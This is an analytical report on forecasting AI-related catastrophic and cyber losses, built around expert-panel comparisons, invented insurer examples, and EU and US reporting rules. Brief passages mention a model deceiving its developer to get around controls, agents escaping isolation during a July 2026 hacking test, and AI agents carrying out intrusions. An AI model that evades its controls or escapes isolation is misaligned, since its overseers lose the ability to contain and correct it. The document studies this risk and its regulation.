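The Delphi study by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, is a good candidate for comparison with a second panel. Its 272 experts estimated the chance that each of 24 AI risks would cause a catastrophe between late 2025 and late 2030. A catastrophe meant, for example, over a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or a global collapse of democracy. If organisations took no extra precautions, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10 percent chance. If those 18 were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

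1 − 0.9¹⁸ = 0.85

The study warns in a footnote against calculating a combined probability, because the experts didn't assess the joint probability and the outcomes are probably correlated. But a reader who sees 18 risks of 10 percent each will wonder what the combined probability is.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the other panel, Wave 9 of LEAP. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, its members estimated the chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance by 2050, and the median superforecaster 70 percent. Both groups gave "a one-in-four chance" by 2031.

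It isn't clear what the one-in-four chance assumes. The sentence before it gives 50 percent by 2035, on the condition that such an event occurs at all. If the condition covers both dates, and means an event by 2050, the experts' chance by 2031 is 0.25 × 0.62, or about 16 percent, and the superforecasters' is about 18 percent. (Multiplying medians is only approximate.)

A coherence check supports this conditional reading. If the experts meant an unconditional 25 percent by 2031, their estimate would rise to only 31 percent by 2035 (0.5 × 0.62 = 0.31) and then to 62 percent by 2050. The yearly risk would be about 5 percent until 2031, 2 percent from then until 2035 and 4 percent from then until 2050. On the conditional reading, it is about 3, 5 and 4 percent over the same periods, which makes more sense for a technology that is spreading.

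| Estimate | Chance by 2030 or 2031 |
|---|---|
| Delphi, 18 independent risks of 10% each | 85% |
| Delphi, complete overlap between the risks | 21.5% |
| Delphi, complete overlap, with pragmatic mitigations | 12% |
| Wave 9, if one in four is unconditional | 25% |
| Wave 9, if it is conditional | 16–18% |

Overlap could account for most of the gap. If every risk led to the same few disasters, the chance of at least one would equal the largest single figure, 21.5 percent for dangerous AI capabilities. The categories overlap, since an AI that helps make a bioweapon belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. But environmental harm and false information are different disasters. If the 18 risks amounted to, say, five independent dangers of 15 percent each, the chance of at least one disaster would still be 56 percent.

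The definitions differ even more than the table suggests. Wave 9's threshold for deaths is 20,000 times lower, so on deaths alone its figure should be much higher. However, the Delphi covers ten kinds of harm, including loss of privacy and of democratic norms, while Wave 9 covers only deaths and financial losses. Wave 9 also requires the harm to come from an event, whereas harm in the Delphi can build up over five years.

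That matters a great deal when harm is measured in money. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (2026) puts the yearly cost of cybercrime at about $500 billion, with a 90 percent range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. As *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* points out, a 20 percent increase, or about $100 billion, would cross common damage thresholds. Over five years, a rise of only 4 percent in the yearly cost would add the same amount. An expert who expects AI to cause that rise could call a catastrophe almost certain in the Delphi and, without changing any belief, answer in Wave 9 that no single event will do such damage. About $100 billion of the $500 billion is spending on defence, so part of the damage counted as a catastrophe might be companies' extra spending on security software.

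The two panels also answered under different assumptions. The 85 and 21.5 percent figures assume that nobody takes additional precautions, while Wave 9's members could allow for any precautions they expected. With what the Delphi calls pragmatic mitigations, its largest figure falls to 12 percent. The Delphi reports averages, while Wave 9 reports medians, which are usually lower than averages when the probabilities are small.

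Sampling is harder to assess. The Delphi's organisers invited 826 people through the two channels they could track, and 163 completed the survey. Other participants came through professional networks and a public self-nomination form. Participants rated only the risks on which they claimed expertise, which may be the ones that worry them most. The survey did not measure what the other four-fifths of those 826 people believed. If the 163 would give AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks a 21 percent chance of catastrophe on average and the rest would give 5 percent, the average for all 826 would be about 8 percent. LEAP draws on a broader group that includes economists and computer scientists, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

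Two other results complicate this explanation. Superforecasters usually give lower probabilities of disaster than specialists, but in Wave 9 they gave a higher one. Metaculus lists a 40 percent chance that an AI malfunction will kill 1,000 people or do $200 billion in damage before 2032. That event has higher thresholds than Wave 9's and excludes deliberate attacks, so it should be less likely, yet its forecast is higher than Wave 9's on either reading. Differences between the groups of forecasters must explain at least some of the gap.

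Definitions and overlap could together explain the whole gap between the Delphi and Wave 9, so the comparison shows that nobody should quote the 85 percent figure, but not that either panel is wrong. Asking thirty members of each panel the other panel's question would show how much of the gap comes from the wording. The Delphi's experts could also directly estimate the chance of at least one catastrophe.

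The organisers of the invented panel can avoid this trouble by giving exactly the same questions to a second panel, whose members come from different employers and can't see the first panel's answers. A panel of language models wouldn't qualify if it searches the web, as AIRO's models do, and could find the human forecasts.

### Cybercrime losses as an early check

An intermediate quantity is a number that will be known soon and whose forecast depends on some of the same beliefs as the forecast of the target. Wave 9 includes forecasts of one such quantity, the cybercrime losses that Americans report to the FBI. These forecasts are the median expert's answers, conditional on how fast AI progresses by 2030.

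| AI progress | 2026 | 2028 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | $25 billion | $35 billion | $46 billion |
| Rapid | $31 billion | $50 billion | $70 billion |

Knutsson (2026) reports in *Cybercrime losses near $21B* that cybercrime losses totaled nearly $21 billion in 2025, up 26 percent in a year. Another 26 percent increase would bring the total to about $26 billion in 2026. The slow forecast is slightly below that trend, and the rapid one requires growth of nearly 50 percent.

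The gap between the 2026 forecasts for rapid and slow progress looks too wide. The experts answered about five months into the year. If losses in those months were the same in both scenarios, losses in the remaining seven would have to be 41 percent higher under rapid progress than under slow. The experts may have reasoned that rapid progress by 2030 would mean AI was already advancing fast in 2026, or they may have wanted the scenarios to look different.

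The result will only weakly distinguish between the forecasts. Suppose that actual totals are typically within 15 percent of a good forecast (an invented figure, treated as a standard deviation on a logarithmic scale). A total of $26 billion would then favour the slow forecast over the rapid one by about 2 to 1, while $35 billion would favour the rapid one by about 9 to 1. Nobody will know which scenario applies until 2030, so an unconditional forecast would be the fairest one to score now. A total well outside $25 billion to $31 billion would still count against the panel, whichever scenario comes true.

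Even a large miss would have several possible explanations, including a change in the share of losses that victims report. Most victims never report their losses. TechSpot's *Online fraud is a $150 billion nightmare for Americans* (2026) compares the $20.9 billion reported for 2025 with an estimated true total of about $150 billion, so victims reported about 14 percent of it. If crime didn't grow but the reported share rose to 21 percent, the FBI's total would reach $31 billion. The estimates of unreported losses are also very uncertain. Fortune's *'What a fool I was'* (2026) compares $15.9 billion in reported scam losses with estimates of more than $500 billion a year.

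AI's share of the reported total may also be small. *Scammers Are Weaponizing AI For Their Nefarious Goals* (Sohail, 2026) puts US consumers' losses to scams that use AI at close to $1 billion. If that is roughly right, doubling those losses would add only about 5 percent to the FBI's total. But victims often can't tell whether a scammer used AI, so the real share could be much larger.

A total of $40 billion would therefore show that the experts had underestimated reported losses, and they should explain why before anybody relies on their forecasts for 2031. But it wouldn't show that they had underestimated AI agents, because many of them based their forecasts on deepfakes and personalised messages that deceive people, which have little to do with an agent breaking into a bank. A total of $26 billion would be equally poor evidence about the risk of such a break-in.

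The insurer needs a test closer to the event it is estimating. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How many global victims of data-leaking ransomware will there be* (2025) asked in June 2025 how many victims there would be in August, and the answer was available on 8 September. But monthly counts vary widely. The same source recorded 965 victims in March and 528 in April, a fall of about eleven times the standard deviation expected if attacks were independent. Victims evidently come in clusters, so a quarterly total would be a better test than a single month.

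Forecasting several quantities also helps to locate an error. For the invented firms, the organisers could ask for forecasts of attempts per firm, near misses per quarter and the share of simulated bank attacks that a new model completes. If the panel gets the simulated attacks right and the attempts badly wrong, it understands the technology better than it understands the criminals. No one yet knows whether accuracy on such questions predicts accuracy over longer periods. The Forecasting Research Institute hopes to learn more when its tournament's questions about 2030 resolve.

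### Repeating the past and removing an expert

Organisers can also apply their method to an earlier date and compare its prediction with what happened. For example, the worm record includes two data-damaging worms in 2017. At the end of 2016, an analyst who had been counting since 2009 would have seen none in eight years, and the Jeffreys prior would have given a 6 percent chance of at least one in 2017. Starting the count in 1998, with two such worms in 19 years, raises that chance to 12 percent.

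One event that happens after being given a 6 or 12 percent chance doesn't discredit the method. An analyst could repeat the exercise for every year since 2000 and check whether such events happen more often than the estimates imply. The analyst would also have to choose the starting year without hindsight. Experts are harder to test this way than a formula, because a security specialist asked for an estimate as of 2016 already knows about the WannaCry attack of 2017. The organisers therefore have to give experts obscure cases with the names removed and check that every document in the briefing existed on the chosen date.

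According to *Validation and Expert Judgement*, organisers can cross-validate performance weights, although nobody knows the best way to split the questions. A simpler check is to remove each expert or calibration question in turn. In a study of Asian carp in Lake Erie, the classical model gave all the weight to one of eleven experts. *Supplementary Online Material Structured Expert Judgment for Asian Carp with Out-of-Sample Validation* reports that removing any one of the other ten experts changed nothing, and that removing any one of the 15 calibration questions left the same expert with all the weight.

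The choice of expert was stable, but the forecast rested entirely on that one person's beliefs, so the supplement is only half right to call the result robust. Two colleagues had slightly higher combined scores for accuracy and information (0.68 and 0.67, against 0.65) but got no weight because the optimised cut-off depends on accuracy alone. Removing the chosen expert changed the forecast by 1.87 on the study's measure of difference. That is larger than seven of the eleven differences between the individual experts and the equally weighted answer, although the supplement places it at the lower end of them.

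The invented panel has a similar weakness. In the calculation with experts A and B, removing A raises the average number of losses from 13.5 to about 20, and the expected annual loss per firm from $540,000 to about $800,000. The insurer would then be relying on B, who did badly on the calibration questions. Changing a single assumption can also move the estimate. If one loss in 130 is a $1 billion loss, instead of the assumed one in 65, the average loss falls from $40 million to $32.5 million. The insurer can list such changes in order of their effect on the premium to see which assumption to investigate first.

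A hostile expert may find what these calculations miss, such as an attack route that nobody on the panel considered. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a Forecasting Research Institute project with 22 forecasters and specialists who disagreed about the danger from AI over the next century. A critic of the invented panel who expects 40 losses a year should also forecast something that will be known by summer, such as the number of near misses. If the critic and the panel make the same short-term forecast, their dispute won't end soon, and the insurer should see both estimates of annual losses. A review that finds no problems is only mildly reassuring, as SaferAI's test with planted errors suggests.

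### Rules for reopening the estimate

Organisers should decide in advance what news will reopen an estimate. Otherwise an insurer may explain away a bad sign because it has just set its prices, or panic after a single well-publicised attack. The rules below are for the invented panel.

| What happens | What the organisers do |
|---|---|
| Six months pass | The estimate expires and the panel answers again |
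| A model that can complete the agreed simulated attack on a bank becomes free to download | They switch at once to the panel's answer for that case, then reconvene it within a month |
| Firms report ten or more near misses in a quarter | They check whether reporting has changed; if not, they update the model |
| Three of ten intermediate quantities fall outside the panel's 90% ranges | They reconvene the panel and ask what it got wrong |
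| Most of the firms adopt a defence that the panel assessed in advance | They switch to the lower answer for that case |
| Investigators confirm one large loss | They change nothing unless the attack used a route the panel had missed |

The last rule may seem complacent, but the panel's median is already five losses a year, so one loss is no surprise.

The thresholds balance false alarms against missed changes. The firms normally report 20 near misses a year, or five a quarter. If these are independent, ten or more will occur by chance in about 3 percent of quarters, or one false alarm every eight years. If the true rate doubles, the rule has a 54 percent chance of detecting the change in the first quarter and 79 percent within two. Clusters like those in the ransomware counts would cause more false alarms, so the organisers might count each campaign once. A well-calibrated panel would also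 miss three or more of ten independent quantities by chance about 7 percent of the time.

Some rules can include the size of the revision. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), models estimated that the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030 would rise by a factor of 1.42 if AI's score on a capabilities index in March 2027 reached the 75th percentile of their forecasts. AIRO repeats its forecasts every week, which is far too often for an insurer to change its prices, but a large change in the forecasts could be another reason to call the panel back early.

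Revisions should be able to lower an estimate as well as raise it. The biology experts in *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs* expected a fivefold rise in epidemic risk if AI gained certain skills, but their forecasts fell back close to the baseline if synthetic DNA orders had to be screened and the models had safeguards. A revision rule based only on the new skills would leave the estimate too high once governments and companies adopted those measures.

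No list will cover every event that might justify reopening an estimate. Wave 9 also included a question about when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released them. An insurer could face the same situation if a capable hacking agent leaked to a few hundred criminals but didn't become free for everyone to download. The organisers should name one person, with no stake in the premium, who can reopen the estimate for a near match and must give written reasons within a week.

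## What boards and regulators ask for and how to report the number

The main new rules on advanced AI in the EU, California and New York require the companies that build the most capable models to assess the risks of those models, but none requires a numerical probability. The rules don't cover the banks and insurers that may suffer the losses. A board or insurance supervisor that wants a number has to decide for itself what to ask for and when to trust the answer.

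### What the EU code requires

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Companies can meet these duties by signing a voluntary code of practice. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code requires signatories to estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk, but they may do so in words. Its example estimates include a score such as "moderate", a pairing of "unlikely" with "high" impact, and a percentage range with a range of damage in euros. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* describes this step as one that "quantifies" probability and severity, but the code does not require numbers.

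Words like "unlikely" cover a wide range of probabilities. The invented panel's 90 percent range for a typical firm's chance of a large loss each year is 0.05 to 4 percent. Most people would call both ends "unlikely", although the upper end is 80 times the lower.

Signatories may lose some of their freedom to report risk in words instead of numbers, because they also promise to use state-of-the-art estimation methods. If numerical risk models such as SaferAI's become normal practice, the EU's AI Office could argue that a rating of "moderate" with no number no longer meets that commitment.

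The decision to release a model depends mainly on what it can do. Signatories define risk tiers by capability and can choose to add risk estimates. Most of the companies' own safety policies also rely on capability, but Jackson and colleagues point out that Meta's starts from outcomes such as the automated takeover of a well-defended corporate network. Magic, a small AI developer, gives a number, a tenfold fall in what it costs an expert attacker to find unknown software flaws or break critical infrastructure. But a bank would still have to work out how many more attacks to expect from that fall in cost.

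Signatories also have to leave a safety margin that allows for the uncertainties in their assessment, including how accurate similar assessments have been. A company can only do this properly if it records and scores its forecasts.

The code has stricter requirements for dates. Signatories must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have already reached, and explain their assumptions. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that a taskforce of signatories has discussed combining the companies' estimates into one industry forecast. An industry forecast could help a panel like the one in the invented example, whose forecasts depend on when a capable hacking agent becomes free to download. However, the companies watch the same trends, so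 averaging their estimates would remove little of the error they share.

The code also requires a company to name the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for releasing a model would no longer hold. The company must update its report on its most capable models at least every six months, unless little has changed or a better model is about to replace them.

### California and New York

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* both define catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful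 human oversight, or evades control.

Neither law attaches a probability to "foreseeable and material", so one developer could decide that a 1 percent chance qualifies and another that it doesn't. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish their method for setting capability thresholds, along with summaries of their risk assessments. They must also send the state a summary of the risks from their own internal use of models, normally every three months. None of these documents has to include a number. Both laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The exception should protect an honest estimate that turns out wrong, but a cautious lawyer might still prefer to describe a risk as "low" rather than give a figure such as 0.4 percent.

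| | EU code | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical probability required | No | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from establishing, or having good reason to believe, that it happened |
| Who receives the report | The AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
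| Public totals | The code binds companies only, so it promises none | Yearly from 2027, without names | Yearly from 2028, without names |

Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley. Both states' systems may end before they produce much data. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a draft federal bill would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies, and let the government block unsafe models.

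### What the reports could add to the record

The state reports will contain very few bank losses, because the threshold is $1 billion. In the invented example, the panel's median is five large losses a year, and one loss in 65 costs about $1 billion, so California would receive a report of one such loss about every 13 years. A flaw that cost 50 firms $40 million each would also count if the state treated it as a single incident and accepted the firms' costs as property damage, which might not include legal fees and lost revenue.

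The requirement that the model acted without meaningful human oversight excludes more cases. People stepped in at several points in the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, so the campaign might not have qualified even if it had done enough damage. An empty first report from California would also be weak evidence that incidents are rare. By the rule of three, a year without an incident shows only that the rate is probably below three a year.

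A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, even if the deception causes no damage. This applies only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The rule is the closest that either state comes to collecting near misses. It is unclear whether the Hugging Face incident of July 2026 would qualify. The agents got around their isolation during a test of hacking skill, but the law requires deception, and lawyers could disagree about whether escaping counts as deception.

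The EU's reports should be more useful, because a serious cybersecurity breach qualifies for reporting whatever it costs. The European Commission wants each report to describe the harm and the chain of events, and eventually the root cause and any related pattern of near misses. An analyst needs the same information to estimate how likely a near miss was to become a large loss. But the reporting period starts only when the developer learns that its model was involved. If criminals run a freely downloadable model on their own computers, the developer has no logs to check and may never find out.

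New York may be in the best position to connect attacks with losses. Its Department of Financial Services also supervises banks and insurers, which already have to notify it of serious cyber incidents. The department could compare these notices with the developers' reports, and the law lets its new office demand more information after an incident.

The reports would supply only a count of incidents, so regulators could publish hours of agent use alongside the totals as a measure of exposure. They could also identify which incidents appear in another regulator's count, since an insurer adding anonymous totals from California, New York and the EU might otherwise count one attack three times.

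Developers may also choose not to report incidents. The maximum penalty for failing to report is $1 million in California and $3 million for repeat violations in New York. A $1 million penalty is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company that brings in $500 million, and it may be less than the bad publicity would cost.

### Solvency II and Basel

Financial regulators have more experience than AI regulators in judging experts' probabilities. Under Solvency II, the EU's rules for insurers, a company must hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. It may calculate the amount with its own model if its supervisor approves. No insurer has 200 years of relevant data, so experts supply some of the assumptions. These experts must have relevant knowledge and experience, and the insurer must tell the users of each assumption how reliable it is and what its limits are.

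Under guidelines from EIOPA, the EU's insurance authority, an insurer that relies on expert assumptions should document who the experts were, their reasons, which alternatives the insurer rejected and how long each assumption stays valid. It should also have independent reviewers examine important assumptions, test how much the result depends on them, and track how far events depart from them.

These demands are sensible, but they concern the procedure more than the expert's accuracy. Solvency II doesn't require the calibration questions that exposed expert B's overconfidence, so an insurer could satisfy the demands by documenting B's forecast perfectly.

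Banking regulators used to allow a similar approach but have since withdrawn it. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, let banks model their own operational losses, such as those from fraud, system failures and lawsuits. Each bank had to hold enough capital to cover its modeled losses in all but the worst year in 1,000. The models combined the bank's own loss records with other banks' losses, measures of its internal controls, and scenarios in which experts estimated rare losses.

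In 2016 the Committee proposed ending this method, called the Advanced Measurement Approach, and its final standard did so in 2017. The Committee explained that the approach was complex and that banks' models differed so much that nobody could compare their results. This had made capital requirements vary more and eroded confidence in them.

Nobody could check from past records which bank's scenarios were right, and each bank saved money if its own estimate was low, but the Committee did not conclude that experts are unable to estimate rare losses. If each bank produced its own estimate for AI agents, the same two problems would arise. A regulator could avoid much of this by running one panel for the whole industry, with one question and published scores, and letting banks argue only about how they differ from the average firm.

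The replacement relies on a bank's size and its losses over the previous ten years. For large banks, a size-based amount is multiplied by:

multiplier = ln(e − 1 + (15 × average annual loss / size-based amount)^0.8)

Suppose a bank has a size-based capital amount of $1.5 billion and its losses have averaged $100 million a year over ten years. Its multiplier is 1, so it holds $1.5 billion. If an AI agent then causes a $1 billion loss, the ten-year average doubles, the multiplier rises to 1.24 and the bank has to hold about $1.86 billion. Banks can't easily manipulate this formula, but it raises the requirement only after the loss. National authorities may also leave out the loss history, which removes even that increase. A supervisor who wants banks to hold capital against a new kind of attack before it happens still needs someone to estimate the risk.

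### The objection that such numbers are too unreliable

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued in 2024 that estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. They consider whether such an estimate could be justified by the frequency of similar past events, as in car insurance, by a well-tested theory, as in estimates of asteroid risk, or by personal judgement. AI extinction has no suitable reference class and no such theory, which leaves only judgement. Nobody can check that judgement, because a good record on ordinary questions is weak evidence of skill on events that almost never happen. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent and the median superforecaster at 0.38 percent, and nobody will find out in time which was closer.

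Their objection is also about legitimacy. They think a government that restricts what people may do owes them a justification they could reasonably accept, and that an uncheckable guess doesn't provide one. They want governments to choose policies that would help under a wide range of risk estimates, including negligible ones.

Murray and colleagues give the usual reply that explicit numbers make disagreements clear and can be proved wrong. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in cybercrime damage and damage stays flat, reviewers know the model needs fixing. A prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to refute. This is a good argument for putting numbers on annual damage but a poor one for putting numbers on extinction, because nobody could review the estimate afterwards.

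Another reply is that refusing to state a number only hides it. Suppose one of the invented banks can buy a monitoring service for $150,000 a year that would halve its chance of a large loss. With an average loss of $40 million, the service pays for itself at this probability:

break-even probability = yearly cost / (share of losses prevented × average loss)

= $150,000 / (0.5 × $40 million) = 0.75 percent a year

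A bank that turns the service down acts as if its risk is below 0.75 percent, even if nobody has written down an estimate. This reply is partly right, but the decision suggests only an upper limit on the bank's estimate. The bank might believe the risk is 0.7 percent or 0.0001 percent, or it might be short of cash. Narayanan and Kapoor could also answer that a published figure has more authority than a private hunch.

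Aviation regulators also set limits on failures too rare to measure directly. Murray and colleagues cite the US limit of less than one per billion flight hours for failures that prevent a plane from continuing to fly and landing safely. A fleet of 1,000 planes, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need over 300 years to fly a billion hours, so regulators can't check a new design against a record either. They accept an estimate because engineers can test the parts and calculate how failures combine, which nobody can yet do for an AI agent and the people defending a bank.

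### How far the objection applies to cyber losses

Unlike extinction, cyber losses have reference classes. The starting range in the invented example relied on judgement only for the agents' share of intrusions, yet its top was still 25 times its bottom. The two medians for extinction differ only eightfold, so the width of the range alone can't justify the objection.

More importantly, evidence can narrow the range for cyber losses. If losses are independent and the true rate is 0.4 a year, the chance of four or more in a year is about 0.1 percent. If the rate is ten a year, the chance of three or fewer is about 1 percent. One year's count would therefore probably rule out one end of the range, and the organisers could use it to correct their next estimate, though they would have to wait for it.

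The legitimacy argument is weaker here too. A bank that buys monitoring spends its own money, and an insurer's customers can go elsewhere. A regulator that sets capital rules does impose a burden on others, but a much smaller one than a ban on a line of research would.

The objection still mostly holds for a rare flaw that causes losses at hundreds of firms in the same year, because a decade without such an event and a panel's 90 percent range are both weak evidence of how likely it is. An estimate can be reliable for ordinary losses but deserve very little trust for losses that hit many firms at once, so a report should present the two separately.

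### When panels differ by orders of magnitude

A board can report a range instead of one probability. Murray and colleagues describe another group's scheme that sorts risks into likelihood bands, each spanning roughly a factor of ten. Bands avoid false precision, but they can hide the distinction a decision depends on. The monitoring service is worth buying above 0.75 percent, so the bank could not decide whether to buy it from a band of 0.1 to 1 percent. Boundaries are more useful where decisions change, which in this case is at 0.75 percent.

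A stress scenario tests whether a firm would survive an event, without estimating the event's probability. An insurer that covers all 1,000 firms could consider what would happen if a shared flaw cost 50 of them $40 million each, for a total of $2 billion. If that would ruin the insurer, it can limit how many clients rely on the same software without first deciding whether to expect such a flaw once in 50 years or once in 500. But the insurer can't use a scenario to set a premium, and someone still has to judge which scenarios are plausible enough to prepare for.

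The International AI Safety Report of 2026, which a large international group of experts wrote for governments, also includes specific scenarios and forecasts to help decision-makers, according to the law firm Trowers & Hamlins. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* notes the report's warning that experts differ widely on how likely a loss of control over AI is. When experts disagree this much, describing several outcomes seems more honest than averaging their probabilities.

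A third possibility is to look for a choice that does tolerably well across the whole range. Suppose the bank could also rebuild its systems for $600,000 a year, which would prevent 90 percent of large losses. The table gives the bank's expected yearly cost, including the cost of protection, at the panel's 5% value, median and 95% value. Regret is how much more the bank pays than it would have paid with the best choice for that rate.

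| Choice (invented) | 0.5 losses per 1,000 firms | 5 losses | 40 losses | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $20,000 | $200,000 | $1,600,000 | $840,000 |
| Buy monitoring | $160,000 | $250,000 | $950,000 | $190,000 |
| Rebuild systems | $602,000 | $620,000 | $760,000 | $582,000 |

In all three columns, monitoring costs only a little more than the cheapest choice, so a director who estimates 0.5 and one who estimates 40 could both accept it without agreeing on the number.

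The method still requires judgement, because the answer depends on where the range ends. If the board raised the top of the range from 40 losses to 100, the largest regret for monitoring would be $1.15 million, and rebuilding would be the better choice by this method. Whoever chooses the top of the range is making a judgement about probability and should have to defend it like any other.

### A one-page report to the board

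A board has perhaps ten minutes for the subject, so the report should fit on one page and start with the decision. The page below is for one of the 1,000 invented firms, a bank that is considering the monitoring service. The figures and reasons on the page are all invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | How many of 1,000 named financial firms will lose over $10 million in 2027 to an intrusion that an AI agent mostly carried out itself? |
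| Estimate and range | Average 13.5, median 5, 90 percent range 0.5 to 40. For a typical firm, the average is a 1.35 percent chance and an expected loss of $540,000 |
| Method | Twelve experts gave private estimates before and after a discussion; the organisers weighted them by their accuracy on ten calibration questions |
| Panel scores | A's 90 percent ranges contained the answer 8 times out of 10, B's 4 times. A has almost all the weight. Weighting A and B equally gives an average of 16.8 |
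| Strongest disagreement | B's median is 20, because B expects criminals to hand most intrusions to agents during 2027. A's is 5, because A thinks a shortage of money launderers will hold them back |
| Decision affected | Whether to pay $150,000 a year for monitoring that halves the chance of a large loss |
| Probability that would change it | 0.75 percent a year, or 7.5 losses among the 1,000 firms |
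| Expiry date | 15 June 2027, or the day a capable hacking agent becomes free to download, if that is sooner |

At the panel's average rate, monitoring prevents $270,000 of expected losses for $150,000, so the page supports buying it. However, on the panel's distribution there is only about a 47 percent chance that the true rate is above the break-even point. Monitoring is worth buying because the losses would be so large if the true rate turned out to be high.

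The page should also include the strongest figure against its own recommendation. The range from comparable events had an average of 3.2 losses. At that average, monitoring would prevent only $64,000 in losses a year. The recommendation therefore depends on trusting the panel, and largely one member of it, over the insurers' claims data. The page should say so, because a director could reasonably object.

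The bank also has to say how it differs from a typical firm. If its own tests suggest that intruders succeed half as often as elsewhere, its chance falls to 0.68 percent and monitoring is no longer worth its cost. This adjustment deserves scepticism, because most banks would like to believe they are better defended than average.

### What a reviewer should ask

A reviewer who knows little about AI can still find most serious faults in an estimate by asking how the organisers produced it, and some answers should lead the reviewer to reject it.

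| Question | Reject the estimate if |
|---|---|
| Who decides whether the event happened, and by what rules? | Nobody does, or two investigators could follow the rules and disagree about a known case |
| Is the headline figure an average, a median or a most likely value? | The authors can't say, or they calculated the expected loss from a median |
| Which comparable events did you start from, and which others did you try? | They tried only the class that supports their answer |
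| Who are the experts, and who gains from a low or high number? | The authors won't say, or everyone works for companies with the same interest |
| How did the experts do on questions with known answers? | Nobody tested them, and their range is narrow |
| May I see the first-round answers and the written reasons? | The organisers deleted unusual answers or kept only the final average |
| What does the estimate assume about AI models and their safeguards? | The assumptions are missing or already out of date |
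| Can one failure cause losses at many firms? | The model treats firms as independent although they share software |
| Which assumption changes the result most? | Nobody checked |
| What would show before the expiry date that the estimate is wrong? | Nothing would |

Other answers may sound bad but are acceptable. A wide range, a dissenting expert or a change since the last estimate often suggests that the organisers have been honest. Giving one expert almost all the weight is a reason for caution, but not for rejecting the estimate if the report shows what it would be without that expert.

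Some faults are also much easier to repair than others. An analyst can test the effect of each assumption in an afternoon, but if the question was ambiguous, the experts may have answered different questions, and the organisers will have to ask them again.

A board that rejects the estimate still has to decide whether to buy the monitoring service. It could use the range from comparable events, 0.4 to 10 losses a year. Over that range, the largest regret is $50,000 for doing nothing and $142,000 for buying the service, so the bank would probably wait and commission a better panel.
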